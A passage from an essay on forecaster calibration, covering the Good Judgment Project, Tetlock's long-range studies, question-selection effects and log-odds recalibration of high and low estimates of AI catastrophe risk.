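A much larger study found that ordinary people can be well calibrated about world events. In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament among five research teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The team did so well that after two years the agency stopped funding the other four.

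Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of these volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked. Nearly two-thirds of the volunteers had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on the task, but the project hadn't chosen them for their expertise on the topics.

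Moore and colleagues measured a person's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely. Confidence averaged 65.4 percent, and 63.3 percent of those outcomes happened. This gap of 2.1 points is much smaller than the 12-point gap among Tetlock's experts. The figures exclude the superforecasters from the second and third years, so they describe good amateurs rather than the very best forecasters.

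The most confident forecasts still fell furthest short of the confidence people claimed. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, so they were wrong twice as often as they should have been. People claimed complete certainty in 7.8 percent of their forecasts (about 38,600), and these came true only 84 percent of the time, less often than the forecasts made with 95 percent confidence.

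| Forecasters | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Odds that would have fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | 90% | About 70% | 2.3:1 |
| Tetlock's experts | "Sure thing" | 73% | 2.7:1 |
| Tetlock's experts | Little or no chance of happening | 85% | 5.7:1 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 95% | 90% | 9:1 |
| Good Judgment volunteers | 100% | 84% | 5.3:1 |

About 6,200 forecasts made with certainty were wrong, but these errors were not all independent, because there were only 344 questions and one surprising event could make hundreds of forecasters wrong at once. The choice of questions may also have made such forecasts look less reliable, because IARPA left out events that it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening.

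Forecasts made with more than 95 percent confidence were generally no more accurate than those made with 86 to 95 percent, and they did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these early forecasts to a baseball player "swinging for the fences", who accepts more strikeouts in the hope of a home run. It is much easier to be certain just before a question closes. On June 29, if nothing has happened, anyone can be nearly sure whether a president will leave office by June 30. Late forecasts like this raise the overall hit rate for certainty, so the rate for early ones is below 84 percent. Forecasts made now about AI over the next ten or hundred years are early ones.

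The project also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test what makes people better calibrated. Some took an hour of online training that explained probability, warned them against overconfidence and told them to begin with how often similar events had happened. Some worked in online teams of about 15, sharing reasons and criticizing one another's forecasts. Untrained people working alone were 4.3 points overconfident. Training cut this to 2.0 points, and training and teamwork together cut it to 0.7. Training mainly made people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. The benefit of the hour's training lasted the whole year.

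Unlike the psychologists in Oskamp's 1965 experiment, these forecasters didn't become more overconfident as they got more information. Their confidence and accuracy rose together as a question neared its end. Their self-rated expertise on a question was a poor predictor of their accuracy and calibration.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Nearly all of these forecasts covered five years or less, and most of the volunteers' questions closed within a year. Longer records are rare, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analyze one in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. It comes from a side project of the original study, and the last outcomes were not known until 2022. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and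 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, and also asked which countries' borders would change or which regions would break away. Eleven of the 34 specialized in proliferation and nine in borders and secession.

Tetlock and colleagues sorted the forecasts by whether they were above or below 50 percent and counted how many of the events happened. The table combines all three periods.

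| Topic | Forecasters | Forecasts above 50% | Of these, happened | Forecasts below 50% | Of these, happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 66 | 77% | 792 | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 83 | 55% | 1,711 | 4% |
| Borders | Specialists | 74 | 76% | 1,066 | 9% |
| Borders | Others | 151 | 73% | 2,238 | 10% |

The analysis doesn't score near-certain forecasts separately, so it can't show how often 95 percent was right. It does show that non-specialists were overconfident in their forecasts above 50 percent about nuclear weapons. Only 55 percent of those forecasts came true, though each was at least 60 percent because people could answer only in steps of ten points. The other three groups may have been well calibrated above 50 percent, depending on how high their forecasts were.

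Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent when a country did so and 9 percent when it didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-specialists. Specialists did no better at forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are much less clear. Whether expertise helps in forecasting AI catastrophe may depend on which of these problems it resembles more.

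Tetlock and colleagues predicted that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study. Proliferation specialists did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, by about four percentage points, but non-specialists overestimated it by six. Both groups' forecasts of border changes were slightly too low. Critics often suspect AI safety researchers of inflating the risk that justifies their work. These results don't rule that out, but they show that specialists in a danger don't always exaggerate it most.

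These findings are fragile. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which appear in both years' questions. Tetlock and colleagues call their samples small and their schedule rushed, and the specialists spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of predicting well. About 65 percent of all the answers were zero, partly because the researchers had told participants to round very small probabilities down.

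They also tested the "almost right" defense by rescoring the forecasts as if some near misses had happened, and their main results didn't change. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' advantage. Counting Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as independent made forecasts about borders look slightly worse, and specialists still did no better than the others.

Few people adjusted their forecasts enough for longer periods. If an event has a 10 percent chance in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 41 percent chance in 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance in the first five years gave it a lower chance over the longer periods than this formula gives. The five-year forecasts about borders were too low, and the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were too high. These results don't fit well with Tetlock's rule of thumb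 that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat, the question in Tetlock's work closest to AI catastrophe. Proliferation specialists gave it 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 percent. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a single run of history whether the true risk was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the world had a 28 percent chance of getting through those 25 years without a war (0.95²⁵). The two groups almost agreed about the full century, at 40 and 42 percent, and nobody can fully score those forecasts until 2097.

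### Feedback and calibration by profession

Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated people studied. Both make explicit predictions and soon learn the results. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance knows the next day whether it rained, and bridge players find out within minutes whether they won as many tricks as they bid. After hundreds of such predictions, someone who is usually overconfident has a good chance of noticing it.

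Forecasters can be well calibrated without being able to predict far ahead, if they learn when to stop being confident. Weather forecasters had learned this, though Gardner and Tetlock wrote in 2011 that weather forecasts were accurate for only a few days and that beyond a week one might as well flip a coin.

Economists get plenty of feedback too, since governments publish growth figures every few months. Yet Gardner and Tetlock say that economists almost always fail to predict recessions. Forecasters learn little about recessions from feedback on ordinary quarters, because recessions are rare and each may have a different cause. Geologists once hoped that understanding earthquakes better would let them predict when and where the next one would happen, but they have largely given up. They can still estimate how likely a large earthquake is over a long period, because there have been many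 earthquakes to count.

Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that feedback helped make the Good Judgment volunteers so well calibrated. That isn't certain, because the volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better than those with one. Knowing that someone would score their forecasts may have mattered as much as seeing the scores. The volunteers also had little to gain from bold claims, unlike experts who appear in the media or sell books.

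People who forecast AI catastrophe lack most of these advantages. Many give no date or definition that would make their forecasts scorable, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. They can still build a record on AI questions that resolve within months, but a good record on those may reveal little about their ability to forecast extinction, just as a good record on ordinary quarters reveals little about an economist's ability to forecast recessions.

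## How much of the measured overconfidence comes from the choice of questions?

A quiz writer can make a group look overconfident by choosing questions with surprising answers, and some critics think psychologists did this unintentionally. If so, people who feel sure are right more often than the quiz results suggest.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on sets of hard questions and underconfident on sets of easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On quizzes with two possible answers per question, overconfidence gives way to underconfidence when people get about 75 percent of the answers right. The philosopher Kevin Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two cities had more people, drawing the pairs at random from the country's 20 largest cities (*Being Rational and Being Wrong*, 2023). On the hard questions, which fewer than 75 percent of them got right,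 they were 75 percent confident and 45 percent correct. On the easy ones, they were 85 percent confident and 92 percent correct.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that people can appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without any fault in their reasoning. The usual explanation is that they don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty, but another cause is the scale. With two possible answers, confidence runs from 50 to 100 percent. If a group gets only half the questions right, its average confidence can't be lower than its accuracy, so any error in its confidence ratings will look like overconfidence. If it gets every question right, any error will look like underconfidence.

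Luck in the choice of questions has the same effect. Suppose four groups are all 75 percent confident and would all get 75 percent right on a very long quiz. On a short quiz, two happen to get questions that suit them and score 80 percent, while the other two score 70. The first two look underconfident by five points and the others overconfident by five, though all four are equally well calibrated.

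Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Afterward it rose by 2.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But the margin of error allowed a true figure of nearly five points, and they warn that each correction brings its own assumptions. Most of the hard-easy effect in their data may be an artifact, but they didn't show that all of it is.

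### What random error does

Random error can also make people look overconfident in the judgments they are most confident about. Researchers who sorted judgments by the objective probability of the event generally found that people were too cautious, while those who sorted them by stated confidence often found that people were too sure. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that perfectly calibrated judgments can produce both patterns if people make random errors when they turn those judgments into numbers.

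Suppose a woman answers 1,000 questions, and her private judgments are perfectly calibrated. She is 70 percent sure of 600 answers, 80 percent sure of 300 and 90 percent sure of 100. But she states her confidence carelessly. At each level, a fifth of the numbers she states are ten points too high, a fifth are ten points too low, and the rest are accurate.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate |
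|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 70% | 420 | 300 | 71% |
| 80% | 320 | 246 | 77% |
| 90% | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

She is 75 percent confident on average and gets 75 percent right, so she has no overall bias. Yet her "certain" answers are wrong one time in ten, because all 20 of them are 90 percent judgments that she overstated. Her 90 percent answers are also too high, because half of them are overstated 80 percent judgments and she has no judgments above 90 percent to understate. At the bottom of the scale, the same errors make her look underconfident.

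This woman's reasoning isn't to blame for random error, but her numbers are no more reliable for that, so someone who hears her say 100 percent should still take it to mean 90 percent.

Real people seem to make errors of this kind. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model with random error to nearly 40,000 answers from their laboratory, and it closely reproduced the calibration curve. The random error in the fitted model was typically about 14 percentage points (a variance of 0.02).

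The most extreme odds in the 1977 experiments are harder to explain as random error. An error would have to multiply the odds by more than 100,000 to turn the 9:1 that people's accuracy justified into a million to one. Random error also wouldn't explain why most people were willing to bet on their answers. Harvey (1997) objects that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

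### Random questions and selected ones

Quiz writers like surprising facts, and this may contribute more to measured overconfidence than random error does. Juslin and colleagues give the example of asking whether New York is farther north than Rome. New York has colder winters, and cold is usually a good guide to latitude, so a sensible person may confidently say yes, but Rome is slightly farther north. If a quiz has too many questions like this, people will look overconfident even if the clues they rely on work well in ordinary life.

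To test this, Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-answer general-knowledge quizzes, covering 130 groups of participants. For 35 of the groups, the researchers running the studies had drawn questions at random from a defined natural set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people. The other 95 groups answered questions that were selected in another way or not described in detail.

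| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average gap in either direction | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on both sets of questions, but they got fewer of the selected ones right. We would expect this if people's confidence matches their accuracy on ordinary questions and quiz writers pick unusually misleading ones.

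Some psychologists had replied that the random questions were just easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared only hard sets of selected and random questions, matched so that people got 65 percent right on average in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. By this comparison, selection explains about half of the overconfidence on hard quizzes, although only 12 of the random sets were hard enough to include.

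Drawing questions at random doesn't always remove overconfidence. Dorst drew his pairs of cities at random, and his subjects were still 80 percent confident but 68 percent correct overall. He hadn't expected the test to be that hard.

Average overconfidence close to zero can also hide errors at the top of the confidence scale. The woman in the example was not overconfident on average, but she was wrong about a tenth of the answers she called certain. Juslin and colleagues note that calibration curves routinely show people getting less than 100 percent right when they say they are certain, which they attribute to random error. Their review is good evidence against a general human bias toward overconfidence on such quizzes, but much weaker evidence that people are right when they claim to be certain.

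Measured overconfidence also depends on how researchers ask for an answer. Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern describe a study in which people gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it 39 percent of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57 percent of the time when they gave the two ends separately. Asking for the ends separately removed almost half of the shortfall, but those ranges still missed the true value more than twice as often as they should have. Moore and Healy (2008) likewise conclude that excessive certainty about one's answers is more persistent than overestimation of one's performance, which turns into underestimation on easy tasks.

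### Deceptive questions

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1977 experiments give a rough idea of how much misleading questions add to measured overconfidence when people are nearly certain. The researchers separated out the deceptive questions, which they defined as those most people got wrong. In the third experiment, people who gave odds of 50:1 or more were wrong on 73.9 percent of their answers to deceptive questions and 8.9 percent of the rest. Well-calibrated people would have been wrong at most 1 time in 51, or just under 2 percent of the time.

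The 73.9 percent figure is weak evidence about people's judgment, because the researchers chose those questions for having many wrong answers. The 8.9 percent figure probably understates how often people were wrong, since it leaves out the questions on which they did worst. Even so, it is more than four times the error rate that good calibration allows at odds of at least 50:1. People gave those odds to answers that warranted only about 10:1. Deceptive questions therefore explain much of the gap between confidence and accuracy in these experiments, but not all of it.

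### When a bad record shows bad reasoning

Dorst's main argument is that a low hit rate does not prove that people are irrational, although psychologists often infer this from it. A hit rate only compares a person's confidence with the truth, whereas her rationality depends on how much confidence her evidence supports. Someone whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook may be confidently wrong about many countries without having reasoned badly. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), describes how to make any rational person look overconfident by collecting claims she has good reason to believe, then secretly removing all the true ones before testing her.

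Dorst thinks we can still infer bad reasoning from a bad record if two conditions hold, which he calls Deference and Independence. Deference means that an observer would adopt whatever confidence the person's evidence supports, which is reasonable if the observer knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Independence means that once the observer knows how much confidence the evidence supports, learning that some of the person's answers are wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be right.

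It matters whether an expert's forecasts are independent, because if ten forecasts all depend on the same theory, ten failures may come from one mistake. For a similar case, suppose an urn holds sixty coins with two heads and forty with two tails, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. It is rational to give each toss a 60 percent chance of heads, but the coin will land the same way every time, so the hit rate will be either 100 percent or zero.

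Deference fails when the observer learns that a test was unusually hard. Dorst imagines a man who gives 80 percent to each of 50 answers. The observer starts out thinking that the man's evidence is equally likely to support any whole percentage from 60 to 99. The man is substantially overconfident if his evidence supports less than 75 percent, and the observer gives that a 37.5 percent chance. If 70 percent of his answers turn out right, the chance rises to 78 percent. But if the observer already knows that the test was hard enough to make each answer ten percentage points less likely to be right than the man's evidence suggested, the same score lowers the chance to 22 percent, because a rational person who was 80 percent confident in each answer would be expected to get 70 percent right.

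Dorst also simulated a perfectly rational test-taker, a woman who guesses how coins will land and knows exactly how biased each one is. On runs where she guessed 60 percent of the coins correctly, her average confidence was 72.7 percent, so she looked almost 13 points overconfident. On runs where she guessed 90 percent correctly, her average confidence was 77 percent, so she looked 13 points underconfident. This hard-easy effect arose because she couldn't foresee good or bad luck.

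But luck can't fully explain hard tests. In an earlier draft, Dorst acknowledges that only about 0.06 percent of the simulated runs had hit rates as low as 60 percent, while real tests are often that hard, so he needs a further explanation, such as misleading evidence on some subjects. And when he compared the simulation with his city quiz, real people's accuracy rose less steeply with their confidence than the rational test-taker's. If his model of the test is right, they fell well short of perfect rationality, though not by as much as a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

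A bad calibration record is still useful. Dorst himself calls calibration scores a great guide to how wrong past judgments were, and so to how to do better. A person deciding how much to rely on a 95 percent estimate of AI catastrophe mainly wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is a separate question from whether the forecaster deserves blame.

### The questions Tetlock left out

Tetlock's study of political experts faces a similar objection. Writing for Econlib (2005), Bryan Caplan points out that Tetlock's questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan takes this to mean that Tetlock left out questions whose answers most experts in the field would consider obvious. In his view, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core findings of their fields. He later argued in *My Defense of Experts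 Against the Leading Expert* that the "dumb" questions are the ones on which experts do much better than random guessing.

This is plausible, but Caplan didn't have data on the missing questions. The economist Robin Hanson called it a fine hypothesis in a comment on the first post and said he hoped someone would test it.

Even if Caplan is right, including easy questions would raise the experts' overall accuracy without improving their accuracy on disputed questions. Suppose experts call 100 forecasts on disputed questions sure things, and 27 percent of them fail, as in Tetlock's study. If they also make 900 such forecasts on easy questions and all of them come true, their overall accuracy on sure things is 97.3 percent, but their accuracy on the disputed questions is still 73 percent. Informed people disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so the lower figure is more relevant.

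Tetlock has since defended a similar choice of questions in the IARPA tournaments, though he was answering the writer Nassim Taleb, not Caplan. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the organizers wanted questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. Questions that are too hard, such as whether the stock market will rise tomorrow, or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war will kill 100 million people tomorrow, don't help to identify good forecasters or train better ones. The tournaments therefore left out events that expert question writers considered less than 10 or more than 90 percent likely.

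Choosing questions this way is good for comparing forecasters, but it makes claims of certainty more likely to be wrong. If the question writers' estimates were sound, a forecaster who knew no more than they did could never justify a probability above 90 percent when a question opened. If she said 100 percent anyway, she would be wrong at least one time in ten. But the Good Judgment volunteers showed very little overconfidence on average, so it can be avoided even on difficult questions.

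### Why a deceptive question is hard to recognize

A correction based on hard or deceptive questions applies to a new claim only if the claim is hard or deceptive in the same way, and the person making the claim can't easily tell whether it is. Someone who gets the New York and Rome question wrong is relying on a clue that has worked for her before, and she feels as sure as she does when it works. The same could be true of someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because past predictions of doom have failed, or of someone who expects it because more capable groups have often displaced less capable ones.

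The size of the correction depends heavily on how likely the question is to be deceptive. In the third 1977 experiment, answers at odds of 50:1 or more were right 91.1 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 26.1 percent on deceptive ones. If a person who gives such odds has a one in ten chance of facing a deceptive question, her chance of being right is 0.9 × 91.1 + 0.1 × 26.1, or about 85 percent. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 59 percent. She can't tell from how sure she feels which figure applies, because people in the experiment gave those odds on both kinds of question. Disagreement from informed people who rely on different clues is a better warning, though she can't tell from it which side has been misled.

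## What does a 95 percent estimate become if it is corrected by these results?

If the records of quiz-takers and forecasters apply to AI catastrophe, we can recalibrate a stated probability by replacing it with the one those records suggest. The simplest method changes 95 percent to between 81 and 90 percent. But that method assumes that an overconfident estimate should move towards 50 percent. If it should move towards 5 percent instead, 95 percent can become 50 percent.

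### The standard correction

The standard correction uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50 percent is 0, 95 percent is 2.94 and 5 percent is −2.94. The correction is a straight line:

new log odds = a + b × stated log odds.

The correction pulls extreme estimates toward 50 percent if b is below 1 and pushes them closer to 0 or 100 percent if b is above 1. The other number, a, moves every estimate up or down. If a = 0 and b = 1, the estimates stay the same.

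*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) explains how to fit the line to a forecaster's record, using predictions of hockey games as its example. The fitted *a* and *b* are the values that make the actual results most probable, treating the games as independent. In effect, *a* matches the average forecast to how often the home team won, and *b* sets how widely the forecasts should spread around that average.

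There is no record of AI catastrophes to fit, so we have to estimate b from studies of other subjects. A single point on a calibration curve can determine only one of the two numbers, so we set a = 0. In the laboratory, people who were 90 percent confident were typically right 75 percent of the time. Those are odds of 9:1 and 3:1, so b = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5. The correction raises the odds to the power b, which here means taking their square root. A 95 percent estimate has odds of 19:1, which become about 4.4:1, or a probability of 81 percent. The Good Judgment volunteers did better. Their 95 percent forecasts came true 90 percent of the time, so b = ln 9 / ln 19, or about 0.75.

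| Stated probability | Stated odds | Corrected, b = 0.75 (tournament) | Corrected, b = 0.5 (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9:1 | 84% | 75% |
| 95% | 19:1 | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 99:1 | 97% | 91% |
| 99.5% | 199:1 | 98% | 93% |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 99.9% | 99% |

If a = 0 and b is above zero, any estimate above 50 percent stays above 50 percent after correction. Someone who started at 95 percent and accepts the laboratory correction should still expect catastrophe, but she should raise the chance of escape from 5 percent to 19 percent. The correction also keeps forecasters' estimates in the same order, so we can't use it to tell which of two forecasters understands AI better.

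The corrected estimates in the bottom rows of the table are probably too high. In the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of 100:1 were right 73 percent of the time, which implies a b of about 0.2, and at a million to one b was lower still. With b = 0.2, Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent becomes 86 percent. The Good Judgment volunteers' hit rate also stopped rising at the top of the scale. The formula can't correct a claim of complete certainty, because the log odds of 100 percent are infinite. For estimates above about 95 percent, it may be better to read the hit rate off the curve than to use a line fitted to lower estimates.

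The defense college officials in Friedman's study would need a much larger correction. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. With these two points we can fit both a and b, which gives b = 0.24 and a = −0.24. The fitted line predicts that their 95 percent statements would be true 61 percent of the time, and the actual figure was 62. But a line fitted to quick survey answers is a poor guide to an estimate that someone has worked on for years.

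### The point towards which estimates shrink

Whenever b is below 1, there is one probability that the correction leaves alone, and it pulls every other estimate towards that one. For the officials it was about 42 percent. *Probabilistic Inference*, a paper on how people distort probabilities, uses a version of the formula that makes this point explicit. Calling it p₀,

new log odds = b × stated log odds + (1 − b) × log odds of p₀.

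Setting a = 0 is the same as choosing 50 percent for p₀. Suppose we choose 5 percent instead, perhaps because we think about one in twenty feared disasters of this kind happens. With b = 0.5, the log odds of the corrected estimate are halfway between those of 5 percent (−2.94) and those of 95 percent (2.94), which is zero, so the 95 percent estimate becomes 50 percent.

The correction b can be thought of as scaling down the forecaster's evidence. Someone who starts at 5 percent and ends at 95 has moved from odds of 1:19 to 19:1, so she must think her evidence favors catastrophe by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. If b is 0.5, the corrected factor is the square root of 361, or 19, which raises her starting odds of 1:19 only to even odds.

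| Point towards which estimates shrink | 95% becomes, b = 0.75 | 95% becomes, b = 0.5 | 0.38% becomes, b = 0.75 | 0.38% becomes, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 90% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 81% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 87% | 69% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 50% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 74% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The choice of p₀ matters as much as the choice of b. Shrinking the 95 percent estimate towards 5 percent with the tournament's b gives 81 percent, and so does shrinking it towards 50 percent with the laboratory's b.

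On a two-choice quiz, 50 percent is the natural point to shrink estimates towards, because someone who guesses at random will be right half the time. But the future of AI has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 95 percent to extinction, 3 percent to survival under the control of AI and 2 percent to everything else. If we shrink each of these towards 50 percent with b = 0.5, we get 81, 15 and 12.5 percent, which add up to about 109 percent. With three outcomes, one third might seem more neutral, but that figure depends on how we divided the possibilities.

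Real forecasts suggest that a suitable p₀ can improve accuracy. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested ways of combining predictions on 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 36 percent of which had turned out to be yes. Using 36 percent as the reference point instead of 50 cut the average squared error from 0.111 to 0.106 and beat every other method tested. Sevilla knew the 36 percent rate only in hindsight, but found signs that it was fairly stable over time.

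Alex Mennen, commenting on Sevilla's post, suggested another way to find a reference point: ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and haven't researched it. Superforecasters are the closest available group, though those who have forecast AI risk did research it. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, was 1 percent. If p₀ is 1 percent, a 95 percent estimate becomes 74 percent with b = 0.75 and 30 percent with b = 0.5.

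The reference point p₀ should reflect what someone would think before hearing the argument for catastrophe, though people disagree about whether any base rate can supply that. A defender of near-certain estimates might set p₀ above 50 percent on the grounds that extinction is the default outcome of building a superintelligence with present methods. But that default is the conclusion of the argument whose reliability is in question, so this counts the argument twice. A critic who sets p₀ at 1 percent because she finds the argument unconvincing makes the same mistake in the other direction.

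The result also depends on which number we correct. In the illustration based on Nate Soares's remarks, a 53 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives give an overall risk of 50 percent. Shrinking the 95 percent to 81 percent lowers the overall risk to 43 percent. Shrinking the overall risk towards 50 percent changes nothing, because it is already 50 percent. Correcting the conditional estimate makes more sense, because that is the near-certain claim.

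### Correcting very low estimates

Anyone who corrects the high estimates has to correct the low ones too, including the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. That figure is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the medians for superforecasters and for AI experts. Extinction meant that AI reduced the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. This table again shows the estimates after shrinking them towards 50 percent.

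| Forecasters and event by 2100 | Median | Corrected, b = 0.75 | Corrected, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 1.5% | 6% |
| AI experts, extinction | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 2.13% | 5% | 13% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 12% | 18% | 27% |

With b = 0.5, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction rises fifteenfold. The same correction raises a 95 percent forecaster's estimate of the chance of escape only about fourfold, because her estimate was less extreme. The correction reduces the gap between their odds from a factor of about 5,000 to about 70.

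Shrinking towards 50 percent gives absurd results for some low estimates. The same superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043 percent. With b = 0.5 this becomes 0.65 percent. If the natural risk had always been that high, our species would have had less than one chance in ten million of lasting 200,000 years, and it has lasted at least that long. The right p₀ for natural extinction is therefore far below 50 percent, so 50 percent is not a safe default for every question. There is no comparable record of surviving advanced AI, so this example doesn't establish what p₀ should be for AI.

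A critic who shrinks high estimates towards 5 percent also has to raise low ones towards it. With p₀ at 5 percent, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes 1.4 percent if b = 0.5 and 0.7 percent if b = 0.75. To defend 0.38 percent as it stands, the critic has to argue either that superforecasters need no correction or that the right reference point is about as low as their estimate.

Some evidence suggests that tiny probabilities are especially unreliable. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risk estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. No choice of b in the tables makes nearly that much difference. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who either had settled views or were used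 to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

The 0.38 percent estimate is also old, since forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. That question was about the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity, not extinction. Shrinking the two figures towards 50 percent with b = 0.5 gives about 13 and 25 percent.

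### Why researchers make pooled forecasts more extreme

The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is the median of 88 people's estimates, so a correction fitted to individuals may not suit it. Researchers who pool forecasts often "extremize" the result, which means moving it away from 50 percent by using a b above 1. This seems at first to contradict the evidence of overconfidence.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent can make it more accurate. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. A person whose considered view is 95 percent can carelessly state a number 20 points too low but not 20 points too high, so random errors pull the average, though not the median, towards the middle. The second reason applies to medians as well. A sensible forecaster gives a less extreme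 number because she knows that others may have information she lacks. The group as a whole has that information, but the average or median of its forecasts still reflects each person's caution.

Individuals can therefore be overconfident while their average is underconfident, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019). Suppose three people each say 95 percent, and the laboratory correction reduces each estimate to 81 percent. Combining the corrected estimates, as in Tetlock's example of the leader's advisers, gives 99 percent if the three people have independent evidence, but only 81 percent if they all rely on the same argument.

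How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that his team typically didn't extremize superforecasters' forecasts, because superforecasters tend to know one another and one another's arguments. The participants in the 2022 tournament also worked in teams and read one another's reasons. So there is little reason to lower the 0.38 percent further, though it is also unclear whether it needs the full correction that an overconfident individual's estimate would.

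The reference point also determines whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, proved that moving an average away from what the forecasters would have believed without their separate information can improve it. That reference point needn't be 50 percent. Their recommended factor approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. They were studying estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and Sevilla adapted the idea to log odds. Suppose a varied group's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe average 20 percent. Multiplying the distance from 50 percent in log odds by 1.73 gives 8 percent. If the group would have said 5 percent without their separate information, multiplying the distance from 5 percent instead gives 44 percent.

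None of this justifies one person making her own estimate more extreme. Extremizing corrects for information that is spread among people, and a single forecaster's estimate already contains everything she knows. If she has read the other side's best arguments and talked to people with different expertise, she may have good reason to be confident, but her estimate should already reflect that, and pushing it further would count the same evidence twice.

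### Why the most confident people are the ones we hear

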